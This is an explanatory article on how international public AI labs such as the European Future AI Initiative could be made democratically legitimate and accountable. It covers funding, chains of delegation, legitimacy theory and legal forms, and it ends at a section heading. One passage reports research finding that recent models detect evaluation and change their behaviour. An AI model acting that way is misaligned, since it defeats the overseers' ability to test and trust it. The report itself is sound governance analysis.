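# Democratic legitimacy and public accountability of international public AI labs

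## What an international public AI lab is, and which ones exist

An international public AI lab is an organisation set up by several states or by a body such as the European Union (EU) to build AI systems, wholly or largely with public money. Very few exist. Governments have shared particle accelerators, telescopes and weather satellites for decades, but private companies, most of them in the United States and China, have trained nearly all of the most capable AI models. On 2 December 2026 seven European governments launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing yet to such a lab. Think tanks and researchers have proposed others, some much larger.

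Such a lab is hard to hold accountable because taxpayers in several countries fund it, no single electorate can vote out its managers, and what it makes may be both valuable and dangerous. Its designers have to decide, preferably before the first large training run, who chooses what it builds, who checks its spending, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### What building a frontier model takes

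A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To make one, engineers train a large neural network on enormous amounts of text, code and images, using computers to adjust the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on human ratings and on tasks whose answers a program can check. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model, so a developer cannot regain control of the weights once they are published or stolen.

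Governments talk about computing power more than any other input. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. The EU wants companies to build seven "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these would be roughly four times as powerful as the AI data centres now running in the EU, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

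Chips are only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the models they examined, and energy at only 2 to 6 per cent. They also found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Few people have run training at this scale, and companies compete hard to hire them. Good data also costs money, and more now that developers pay experts to write examples.

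In *Europe Launches EFAI*, a 2026 press release from the Élysée, the French president's office, EFAI's founders give one reason for states to pool these resources. They argue that some research is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than a university lab can provide, and that no single European country or company can assemble the resources.

The other answer is dependence on foreign companies. McNeil cites a European Commission report which lists the five largest cloud providers in the EU, all American, and warns that relying on such firms exposes European data to foreign access and risks disruptions to service. Some European leaders fear that foreign governments could use that reliance against Europe.

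These two reasons call for somewhat different labs. A lab meant for long-term research can succeed by publishing ideas that others turn into products. If the aim is independence, the lab has to produce models good enough that hospitals, ministries and companies switch to them, and it has to keep them that good year after year against competitors with more money.

Pooling also does not remove some European disadvantages, such as electricity prices that can be two or three times those in the United States and China. But based on Cottier's cost breakdown, tripling the price of energy would add only about 4 to 12 per cent to the cost of developing a model, so expensive power is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of chips and experienced people.

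### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

Advocates of pooling often call their idea a "CERN for AI". CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a treaty organisation, meaning a body with its own legal personality that states create by agreement. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to share machines that none of them could comfortably afford alone. The name "CERN for AI" now covers at least four quite different arrangements.

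Sometimes it means shared computing, where governments buy the machines and outside researchers and companies apply for time on them. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the comparison in this sense when she announced the plan for gigafactories in February 2025. The main governance problem is deciding who gets time, at what price, and who hears complaints from rejected applicants.

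"International public AI lab" can also mean a research network, in which universities and institutes in many countries share grants, students and meetings, but researchers stay employed by their home institutions. The network must account for its budget, but it has little central power because each institute still answers to its own university or ministry.

Others mean an institute that only tests models for dangerous abilities, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does nationally. An international version would need access to companies' secrets and enough independence to publish unwelcome findings. Its mistakes could be serious, but it would not create a powerful new model.

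The fourth arrangement is a lab that trains models itself. Questions of democratic control are most pressing here, because the lab's managers make decisions that don't arise in the other three. They decide whether to train a system that might help someone break into computer networks or design a pathogen, who may use it, and whether to make it open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Some of these decisions are irreversible, and they affect people in countries that never joined the lab.

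The comparison with CERN is weakest on openness. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. That obligation suits CERN because hardly anyone could misuse its discoveries. A lab that trains frontier models may have good reasons to keep some of its results secret, and will then have to account for its work to a public that cannot see all of it.

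The categories overlap in practice. A lab that trains models may use computers from a shared computing programme and recruit from a research network, as the European projects of late 2026 do.

### What exists in December 2026

The computing is the oldest part. EuroHPC is a joint undertaking for supercomputing, a type of EU body set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a shared research programme. Its network of 19 AI Factories offers computing and support to start-ups, researchers and public agencies, and the gigafactories will join that network, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. In April 2026 EuroHPC opened a €25 million call for projects to coordinate the Factories and their smaller partner sites, called Antennas (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

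RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the research network. The Commission launched its €107 million pilot phase in November 2025, according to Gülen's *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (2025). A year later it picked a consortium, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), to run the pilot of a "virtual institute". The University of Copenhagen leads ELAI, which has 33 partner and 21 supporting institutions in 17 countries, including Japan and Canada. ELAI starts work on 1 January 2027 with €17 million over five years, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). Split evenly among the partners, that is about €100,000 a year each, which might pay for one or two researchers. RAISE also accepts gifts in kind, such as model access and computing time,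 and Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the first to pledge them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

OpenEuroLLM trains open language models for the EU's languages. It is a consortium of about twenty universities, companies and computing centres that began work in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, more than half of it from the EU. It comes close to the definition of an international public AI lab, but it is a fixed-term project with no permanent institution behind it, and its budget is small for the field.

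The **European Future AI Initiative** (EFAI) is the most ambitious of these projects. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission, and heads of state and government launched it at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris. According to the Élysée, it will be an open, non-profit research lab that brings national and European computing power, data and staff together in one place. It should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris tech creators summit* (2026) reports that eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, pledged on the day of the launch to speed up AI development. This appears to be a separate venture.

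EFAI grew out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France and Germany announced in November 2025 at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. Thirteen months later the project had seven founding governments instead of two, as well as private partners, and "Frontier" in its name had become "Future". The new name may reflect a change in goals. The founders now say they want to go beyond large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, and they stress scientific breakthroughs and new start-ups. Telecompaper, however, describes a joint lab to work on frontier models. A lab that looks for new methods at modest scale needs lighter controls than one that trains the most capable system it can, and it is not yet clear which of these EFAI will be.

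The founders say more than €1 billion will be available to start. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The two the Élysée names are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip maker AMD. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years.

A budget of 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, roughly a ninth of the minimum size of one planned gigafactory. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so EFAI could in principle do three training runs of that size a year if it did nothing else. Leading models have since moved well beyond Llama 3.1. This is enough computing for serious research and for training sizeable models, but probably not enough to keep up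 with the largest companies using their own methods, which may be one reason the founders talk about different methods.

Most of the cash announced so far for EFAI is private, while the public contribution is mainly computing time. At an illustrative price of €2 per GPU hour, the public contribution is worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over the five years, somewhat more than the €800 million from the companies. At €1 per hour, it would be worth €500 million, less than the companies' contribution. Whether EFAI counts as "largely" public therefore depends on how computing time is valued. A company's claim to a say in decisions might also depend on this, if the founders decide that influence should follow contributions.

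The pool includes both national and European computing power, and the EU budget helps pay for the European part. Citizens of the twenty member states that did not found EFAI therefore help pay for this computing power too, which gives them a stake in EFAI.

Little information is available about the lab's governance. It will be a non-profit set up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU member states can use to run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals needed to establish it. The lab has an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member, Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS.

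Most questions about the lab's governance remain open because no published statutes settle them yet. These include how votes will work among the seven governments, what rights the private partners get for their €800 million, and who can refuse a training run or a release. Openness is a stated aim, but "open science" can mean published papers, published weights or both, and a promise to publish everything would be hard to keep if the lab built something dangerous. The founders have between four and seven months to settle these matters before work begins, going by Telecompaper's timetable. That is short for a negotiation among seven governments and several companies, and rules left until later will be harder to write once people have jobs and projects to defend.

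### The larger proposals

EFAI is small compared with what some of its advocates have asked for. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published the most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in January 2025. *Building CERN for AI* proposes a lab that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI at the frontier and give Europe its own capability. EU countries would form the core, and close partners such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland could join. CFG estimated that the lab would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, so one year would cost about ten times EFAI's starting funding.

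The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) proposes a partnership that extends beyond Europe. Countries that have strong researchers, capital and industry but could not match the United States or China alone would build advanced AI together. A wider membership divides the cost among more governments but does not reduce the total. A lab that aims at the frontier has to spend on the scale of the companies already there, and because their spending keeps rising, a budget that looks sufficient when the agreement is signed may be too small by the time the machines are running.

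"Airbus for AI" uses an industrial company as its model. Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German consortium, and Spanish and British manufacturers joined over the following decade. Governments lent much of the development money and tied repayment to aircraft sales. The AI version would combine the talent and computing of several middle-sized powers in one enterprise, whose purpose would be to supply customers with models they use. Public money would fund its early years, and sales would then cover a growing share of the cost. This is attractive to finance ministries, but it also means the enterprise would increasingly answer to its customers, whose wishes may differ from those of the citizens who funded it at the start.

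### Accountability and the chain of delegation

A body is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens divided accountability into stages of information, debate and consequences in an influential 2007 article.

Suppose EFAI's future director uses 30 million GPU hours, almost a third of a year's allowance, on a training run that fails. The governments first need to find out, through a report that gives the figures in time to be useful. They then need to question the director about why nobody stopped the run earlier, with help from advisers who can tell a reasonable gamble from carelessness. Finally, they need the power to respond, such as by cutting the budget, changing the rules or dismissing the director. If any stage is missing, the others lose most of their value. A glossy annual report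 that nobody may question serves only as publicity. An advisory committee can ask excellent questions but can seldom dismiss anyone, so it cannot replace a body with that power.

In a democracy, the lab must ultimately answer to voters through a chain of delegation, the steps by which authority passes from voters to parliaments, ministers, board members and lab managers. In Poland, for example, voters elect the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, which gives a new government its confidence or refuses it. A minister in that government, such as the minister for digital affairs, sends an official to the assembly of the consortium's members. EU law requires every EDIC to have such an assembly and a director appointed by it. The director hires the managers, who decide how the lab's chips are used from week to week.

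Explanations are supposed to go back along the same route, from the managers to the director and the assembly, then to the minister, the Sejm and the voter, but some information is lost at every step. The director knows far more about the training run than the official from Warsaw, and the official knows more than the minister, who has perhaps ten minutes for the subject.

Accountability is probably weakest at the assembly. The Sejm can bring down Poland's government, but Poland is one of seven founders, and the other members can outvote it unless the statutes give it a veto. The minister can then truthfully tell the Sejm that Poland opposed the decision, while the other six ministers can tell their parliaments that it was a joint one, so no parliament has anyone clearly responsible to hold to account.

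The private partners, Schwarz Digits and AMD, are outside the chain that links voters to the lab. They answer to their owners, and any influence they gain over EFAI will not have come from voters. Sankowski's place on the advisory committee is less clear-cut, because his institute is subordinate to the Polish ministers for digital affairs and national defence, according to Nauka w Polsce. He may well sit there purely as a scientist. But a voter trying to work out who influenced the lab would have good reason to ask whether advisers speak for themselves or for the governments that oversee their employers, and the statutes could easily specify this.

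Long chains of delegation are not unusual. Voters do not choose central bankers or judges either, and many people think that is for the best. But a central bank has a narrow task and publishes figures by which outsiders can judge it, whereas a lab like EFAI will choose its own research directions in a field that few members of parliament can follow. The voter in Kraków has one ballot every four years or so to express her views on the lab, taxes, hospitals and everything else the government has done.

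## What would make such a lab legitimate

Whether one ballot every four years or so gives the voter in Kraków enough control depends on the standard used. Political theorists have proposed several standards for organisations above the state. They disagree mainly about how much democracy such an organisation needs and what can make up for the democracy it lacks.

Legitimacy here means the right to make binding decisions or use public power. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among the people concerned that an institution has that right. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call these the normative and sociological senses of the word. They observe that disputes over the World Trade Organization (WTO) are usually about whether it has the right to rule, which opinion polls would not settle.

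A lab can be popular without being legitimate. If its managers hide a failed safety test, it may stay popular for years because its chatbot is free and good. A lab that consults widely and publishes its accounts may still be unknown or disliked. Popularity still matters, because parliaments will not keep funding a lab their voters reject. Good performance does not guarantee legitimacy either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives the example of social media companies, which let far more people publish but still faced a legitimacy crisis as users asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

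Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. People disagree too much about justice to make it a condition of legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane add that progress towards justice needs working institutions. Calling an institution legitimate but flawed means that its critics should try to reform it before they consider abolishing it.

Legitimacy matters most to the members who lose a vote. Suppose Poland opposes a training run and the other members of EFAI outvote it. If the lab is legitimate, Poland has a reason to keep supplying its share of the computing and to argue for a different decision next time. Otherwise, Poland will stay only as long as leaving would be worse for it.

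### Input, output and throughput

Much of the European debate uses the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy. An institution gains input legitimacy through participation, when its decisions follow from demands that citizens make, mostly through elections. It gains output legitimacy by solving problems that citizens need solved. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) ties the pair to Abraham Lincoln's phrase, with input as government by and of the people and output as government for the people. The paper adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficient, open and accountable the process between input and output is, and on whether organised groups get a hearing in it.

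A designer can turn each of these into a test.

- **Input:** Take the lab's largest project of the past year. Could an elected parliament have changed or stopped it before the lab spent the computing time? If ministers learned of the project from a press release, the lab fails.
- **Output:** Before work starts, the founders write down something that members could not get as well elsewhere, such as a medical model that hospitals in four member countries use every day by 2031. In 2031 somebody outside the lab checks.
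- **Throughput:** Give a journalist in Helsinki the lab's public records. Within a day or two she should be able to find out who approved a given training run, what it cost, who objected and how the managers answered.

The input test can be met in two ways, because people whose interests conflict can justify decisions either by the widest possible agreement or by majority (Scharpf 1998). With seven governments, seeking the widest agreement gives each one something close to a veto, while majority rule makes some taxpayers fund what their own representatives rejected.

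A research lab is poorly suited to making up for low scores on the other tests with a high score on output. Scharpf concluded that the EU has to rely mainly on output, because Europeans lack the common identity that would make them accept being outvoted by one another. Lab managers will like this argument, since most people would rather answer for results than for procedures. But basic research often fails, so a lab that relied on output alone would be legitimate only in its good years. Successes also take years to show, and by then the lab has spent the money and released whatever it released.

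Good procedure is not enough either. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput legitimacy is indispensable but cannot replace input or output legitimacy. If the lab builds something no electorate wanted, thorough records of its meetings do not change that. In her earlier paper, Schmidt is more hopeful that improving one kind of legitimacy can strengthen the others. But she also describes an awkward split that EFAI will probably inherit from the EU, where voters and parties argue at home while officials make and carry out policy in Brussels.

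### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, applied to a lab

Buchanan and Keohane offer the fullest standard, after rejecting three simpler ones. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but the chain of delegation is so long that the popular will barely affects what officials do, and a weak state has little choice but to join a body like the WTO. Global democracy would need a worldwide public that discusses common problems, and none exists.

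Some philosophers dispute that last step. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini considers four readings of the slogan in her title and concludes that none supports the sceptic's case. Even if she is right about global democracy as an ideal, a lab that opens in 2027 will need another source of legitimacy, because no world electorate will exist by then.

Their own standard combines the continuing consent of democracies with three substantive criteria and a demand for information. They treat the three criteria as matters of degree, so an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets. An institution can be excused for falling short if the alternative is bad enough.

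They had in mind bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council, which issue rules and penalize breaking them. A lab that builds models doesn't order anyone to do anything, but unlike a car maker, it may still need a right to rule, because it spends taxes that people had to pay and its releases can expose people to dangers they cannot decline. If ministries then build its models into schools or benefit offices, the lab's choices about how they behave begin to work much like rules. Abiri goes further and argues that AI systems already govern, since they rank speech and filter job applicants.

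The more important difference is timing. Buchanan and Keohane count on institutions to correct their mistakes after outsiders criticise them. States can repeal a bad trade rule, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Checks on irreversible steps therefore have to come beforehand, which changes how each criterion applies.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights keep consenting to it, perhaps by reaffirming the treaty at intervals. All seven founders of EFAI are democracies, so its founding easily meets this test, but later consent is harder to establish. A government that has lent its public computers and watched its best researchers move to the lab will find it hard to leave. Agreeing to a research lab in 2026 also doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the lab can build in 2030. Consent should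 therefore expire on a fixed date, and also whenever the lab moves to a much larger scale or a riskier kind of system. Leaving the lab would also protect a country less than leaving other institutions does. A state that quits the WTO escapes most of its rules, but models the lab had already released would still affect a country after it left.

Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security, liberty and subsistence. A Security Council blacklist harms a named person directly, whereas a lab would more often cause harm through other people's actions, for example when someone uses its model to plan an attack. In that case nobody at the lab has violated a right in the ordinary sense, but the victims have a fair complaint if the managers saw the danger and took few precautions. The criterion therefore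 has to cover recklessness when it is applied to a lab.

The requirements for legitimacy should not extend much further. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and no one else is doing the job. People will tell a well-equipped public lab that it must cure rare diseases and preserve languages with few speakers. These may be excellent projects, but the lab does not lose its legitimacy by declining them.

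The comparative benefit criterion is harder for a lab to meet than for a rule-making body. It requires an institution to provide goods that people could not otherwise obtain, and it requires that no feasible alternative would provide significantly more, unless switching to it would be excessively burdensome. The WTO has few rivals because a second set of world trade rules would defeat much of the purpose, but governments have many alternatives to a public lab. They could buy access to a company's model, adapt an open-weight one, or give the money to universities. EFAI's founders say that some research is too long-term for venture capital. That claim was reasonable in December 2026, but it might stop being true if a company does the same research and publishes it.

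Independence is also a benefit, but its value, like that of insurance, will not show up in a comparison of test scores. The founders should say how much of the budget they are spending on it. Otherwise managers can blame any disappointing model on the need for independence.

Institutional integrity fails when an institution's conduct departs badly from its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own accountability procedures. Buchanan and Keohane also cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s enforced its loan conditions less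 strictly on countries with powerful allies.

In a lab, the equivalent breaches would be less dramatic at first. The lab might give a private partner's product computing time that the statutes reserve for open research, or its managers might waive a safety threshold for a project that a large member wants. Founders also have a reason to promise only as much openness as the lab can sustain, because breaking that promise would itself be a breach of integrity.

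The last part of the standard concerns information. Outsiders usually cannot check directly whether an institution meets the other criteria, but they can see whether it answers their questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to the used car market, where a buyer may assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. People must be able to get the information without unreasonable effort or expense and in a form they can understand, so releasing a large number of documents is not enough. The information must also reach those who can act on it and have some motive to do so.

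They also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, meaning who receives the reports, what standards the recipients use to judge the lab and whose interests they represent. A lab that reports on time to seven finance ministries might satisfy all seven and still fail to meet this condition if nobody else can argue that health ministries or foreign researchers should receive the reports too.

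This part is the hardest to carry over, because a trade official knows what a trade rule says, but the people who train a model do not fully know what it can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to weights and training logs does not restore oversight. He scored six existing arrangements for governing AI on six criteria from political theory, and found that legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct systems. The scores are one person's judgement, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. Even so, outsiders need a chance to test the model as well as read about it. Some findings will have to stay secret. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this with a strong presumption of openness that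 an institution can rebut, so the lab would have to justify any secrecy.

### Can indirect control be enough?

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the influential democratic theorist Robert Dahl argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He reasoned that citizens of democratic countries already find it very hard to control their own government's foreign policy, and have no reason to expect more control over decisions that several governments take jointly, further away and with less public debate. Real control would need something like international parties competing for office, and Dahl saw little prospect of that.

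In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) replies that Dahl and others compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. Real democracies hand many decisions to courts, central banks and expert agencies because voters have limited time, majorities cannot be trusted to respect minorities, and small organised interests would otherwise capture policy. He would give an international body the benefit of the doubt if it performs about as well as the national arrangements it replaces.

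The EU, his test case, passes. It could spend only about 1.3 per cent of its member states' combined output, and it left most implementation to national administrations. Under the rules at the time, a law needed between 70 and 100 per cent of governments' weighted votes. Ministers act on instructions from elected cabinets, and a directly elected parliament can amend or reject much of the legislation.

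Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, object that he leaves out open competition over leadership and policy, which even the most minimal theories of democracy include. Voters can vote out a national government and get a different programme. The objection seems right for EFAI, because an election in one founding country replaces one member of the assembly and doesn't change the research programme.

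Moravcsik's checks also work less well in a lab than in a legislature. The EU's many veto points are reassuring because a proposed law cannot pass until enough people agree. In a lab, the director's teams keep training models unless somebody stops them, so a rule that makes collective decisions difficult can leave the staff freer. Veto points restrain the lab only if its statutes forbid certain steps without prior approval. The check from national administrations is also lost, because national governments have to put most EU directives into effect, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model the day it is released.

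Moravcsik usefully suggests looking at what democracies do at home in similar cases. They insulate some decisions about dangerous products from politics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides which AI medical devices may go on sale. Rost rates its accountability as strong because it reviews evidence beforehand, publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can order products off the market. But the FDA does not make the devices, so this precedent supports having an independent body judge risky products and gives little support to a lab that is insulated from politics and approves its own.

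He doubted that his favourable verdict on the EU would carry over to other bodies, because it depended on member states remaining influential, democratic and technically competent. EFAI's founders are democratic, but few ministries anywhere could tell whether a proposed training run was wise. The indirect control he describes also runs through national governments, so it does nothing for a nurse in Dhaka, whose government has no seat, if someone uses a European model to attack her hospital.

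Indirect control with checks is therefore a reasonable standard for EFAI's budget and ordinary research, where mistakes mostly affect the members, who can correct them. It is too weak for the release of a powerful model. Dahl's pessimism is useful there, because a designer who accepts that the lab will not be democratic has to find other ways to protect people who cannot influence it by voting.

### Who counts as the public

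Who should have a vote in such a lab is hard for democratic theory to answer, because people cannot vote on the question until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. The three main candidates are those who pay for the lab, those subject to its decisions, and everyone affected by them.

Making a lab accountable to those who pay for it is simple and fits how governments think. For EFAI, those funders would include Schwarz Digits and AMD as well as taxpayers across the EU, which shows the weakness of the idea. Buchanan and Keohane say the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but that this does not ensure a proper hearing for the people who live with its decisions.

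The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* uses the WTO to distinguish being subject to decisions from being affected by them. A country outside the WTO is not subject to its rules, but the tariffs those rules shape still affect the people who live there. The group subject to a lab's decisions is small, perhaps its staff, researchers who apply for computing time and users who accept its licence. This group would leave out nearly everyone a dangerous release could hurt.

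In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin found that the wider principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, was more demanding than its supporters had noticed. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. He argued that avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving almost everyone a say on almost everything.

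Critics take this as a reason to drop the principle. Robert Nozick gave an example in 1974 in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. A lab's competitors would have the same sort of claim, since a good free model might ruin them. Defenders reply that only serious effects on important interests, such as safety or livelihood, should count, but then somebody has to decide which effects qualify.

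The lab can answer to different groups for different decisions. Taxpayers' representatives can reasonably control the budget, and people who use the lab's computers or models should help set the terms of access. People whom a release could seriously harm, wherever they live, have a claim to protection and a hearing, though not to a vote. Most governments now give them less than this.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane gave this distinction its usual form in a 2005 article, *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. In their delegation model, those who hold power answer to whoever entrusted them with it, while in their participation model they answer to the people their actions affect. The article lists seven mechanisms either group might use to hold them accountable: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and reputational. A member government can use nearly all of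 them because it helps appoint the director and fund the lab, but the nurse in Dhaka can use very few. She did not appoint anyone, she has no budget to withhold, and she may not be able to sue if the lab has an international organisation's immunity from national courts.

She must rely mostly on criticism by other scientists and damage to the lab's reputation. It would help to divide the work as Buchanan and Keohane suggest, with independent groups around the world doing the monitoring, because they are many and hard to fool all at once, and national legislatures imposing the penalties. This works only if some member's parliament is willing to act on behalf of foreigners, and Buchanan and Keohane themselves point out that democracies tend to disregard the interests of people outside their borders. The statutes can reduce this dependence on goodwill by obliging the lab to answer serious objections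 from non-members before a release.

### Is a public lab more legitimate than a private one?

Most writing on AI governance assesses arrangements by their results, such as fewer accidents or a fairer spread of benefits. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that results are only half of the matter. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) says that democratic legitimacy depends on whether the affected public has had a say, directly or through representatives, and on what authority the decision-making body holds. It separates access to power, which concerns participation and political equality, from the exercise of power, which concerns effectiveness and accountability, so a lab with a perfect safety record could still fail on access.

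Erman and Furendal wrote about who makes the rules for AI, but their argument also supports public labs. A company's directors decide what to build because its owners appointed them. However careful they are, the public did not give them that authority. Abiri (2026) makes the same point about Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. He argues that such a panel can improve how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta having it. A public lab at least has a chain of delegation from the public, and its founders can tell it to do work that no shareholder would fund.

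However, in the libertarian tradition that Moravcsik describes, the main purpose of democracy is to protect people from arbitrary government. On that view, giving governments their own powerful AI looks like a step backwards. Governments, unlike companies, can tax and arrest people, and a government that builds the models, regulates them and uses them in its police and benefit offices has fewer people to tell it that it is wrong.

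Public bodies have already done serious harm with much simpler systems. Tallberg and colleagues recall that Australia had to rescind 400,000 welfare debts wrongly issued under an automated scheme to detect overpayments. In the Netherlands, an algorithm led the authorities to mistakenly demand that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Both cases show what a state can do to people who have little means of resisting, but the Dutch case also shows that a government can be held to account. It resigned over the affair, and a company's customers cannot make its board do that.

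Sharing a lab among several states reduces the danger that any one of them turns it against its own citizens or neighbours, because the others have some reason to object. But it also somewhat weakens democratic control by lengthening the chain of delegation between voters and the lab. A lab with a monopoly would be more worrying than one that competes with companies and other public labs, because users and researchers could not go elsewhere. A company may also be easier to hold accountable in court than a lab that governments set up by treaty, since people can usually sue a company but the lab may have legal immunity.

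On balance, public ownership gives a lab a better claim to spend taxes and to choose its work for the common good, but not to impose risks on outsiders, who chose neither a public lab's ministers nor a private lab's shareholders. To earn the right to impose such risks, the lab needs limits that bind its owners as well as its managers. These include a ban on secret use by any member state's police or intelligence services and a requirement that an outside body judge dangerous releases.

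### A checklist for a draft statute

A designer can ask the following questions about any draft. If the answer to either of the first two is "no", the project should stop until the founders have fixed the problem, because the harm may be irreversible. The answers to the remaining questions are matters of degree.

- Does someone independent of the director and the funders have to approve steps that nobody can undo?
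- Do the statutes rule out some uses and some levels of risk, whatever the members vote for?
- Does each member's consent lapse at a fixed date, and whenever the lab moves to a much more powerful kind of system?
- Can a parliament that wants to leave do so without losing the computers and data it lent?
- Have the founders named the benefit they expect, the alternative they compared it with, and the date on which an outsider will check?
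- Can a stranger find out who approved a large project, why, and at what cost?
- Must the lab answer serious objections from people outside the member countries before it releases a model?
- Can outsiders challenge the terms of accountability, including who receives the lab's reports?
- Would the other members notice if one government or company began to use the lab for its own ends?

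## Choosing the legal form

The lab's legal form determines whether parliaments vote on the lab, which courts can hear a case against it and how a member can leave. States that want a joint lab can sign a treaty, ask the EU for a joint undertaking, apply for a European consortium, register a non-profit in one country, or set up a jointly owned company.

### A treaty organisation

Diplomats negotiate a treaty and governments sign it. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, which usually means a vote in parliament. France's constitution, for example, requires a law before the state can ratify a treaty that commits public money, and Poland's requires one before the country joins an international organisation. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it.

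CERN took just under three years to establish legally. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, convened the first conference in December 1951, governments signed the convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Governments also created a provisional council in February 1952, which hired staff, chose a site near Geneva and began designing the accelerator before the convention was ratified. Voters in the canton of Geneva backed the site in a referendum by about 16,500 to 7,300. Builders started digging in May 1954, four months before the organisation legally existed.

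A treaty is hard to change. At CERN, for example, every member must accept an amendment to the convention. Members can agree to dissolve CERN, and it must dissolve if fewer than five remain. Leaving is fairly easy. Members could not leave during the convention's first seven years, but since 1961 any of them has been free to give notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

### A joint undertaking

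To establish a joint undertaking, the Commission proposes a regulation, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopts the regulation by qualified majority. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) write in *Building CERN for AI*, the CFG plan, that the Commission establishes joint undertakings, but Article 188 of the EU treaty gives that power to the Council. So ministers who answer to national parliaments decide, while the only directly elected EU institution can only comment. The other governments can outvote one that objects. The objecting country need not take part, but its taxpayers still contribute through the EU budget.

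EuroHPC began in November 2018, ten months after the Commission proposed it, and Petropoulos and colleagues cite this as proof that its legal form is quick to set up. However, the Commission ran EuroHPC until it became autonomous in September 2020, 32 months after the proposal. CERN took 33 months from its first conference to the day its convention took effect. These periods don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference in speed between the two legal forms is smaller than the ten-month figure suggests.

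The Council can also change a joint undertaking quickly. In 2024 it added AI Factories to EuroHPC's tasks less than five months after the Commission asked. This is convenient when technology moves fast, but it means a lab's mission could grow substantially without any parliament's consent. EuroHPC's current regulation expires at the end of 2033, so the Council must at least decide whether to continue it. A participating state can leave on six months' notice, though it still owes its share of what EuroHPC has already committed. If the EU withdraws, EuroHPC closes.

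### A European consortium

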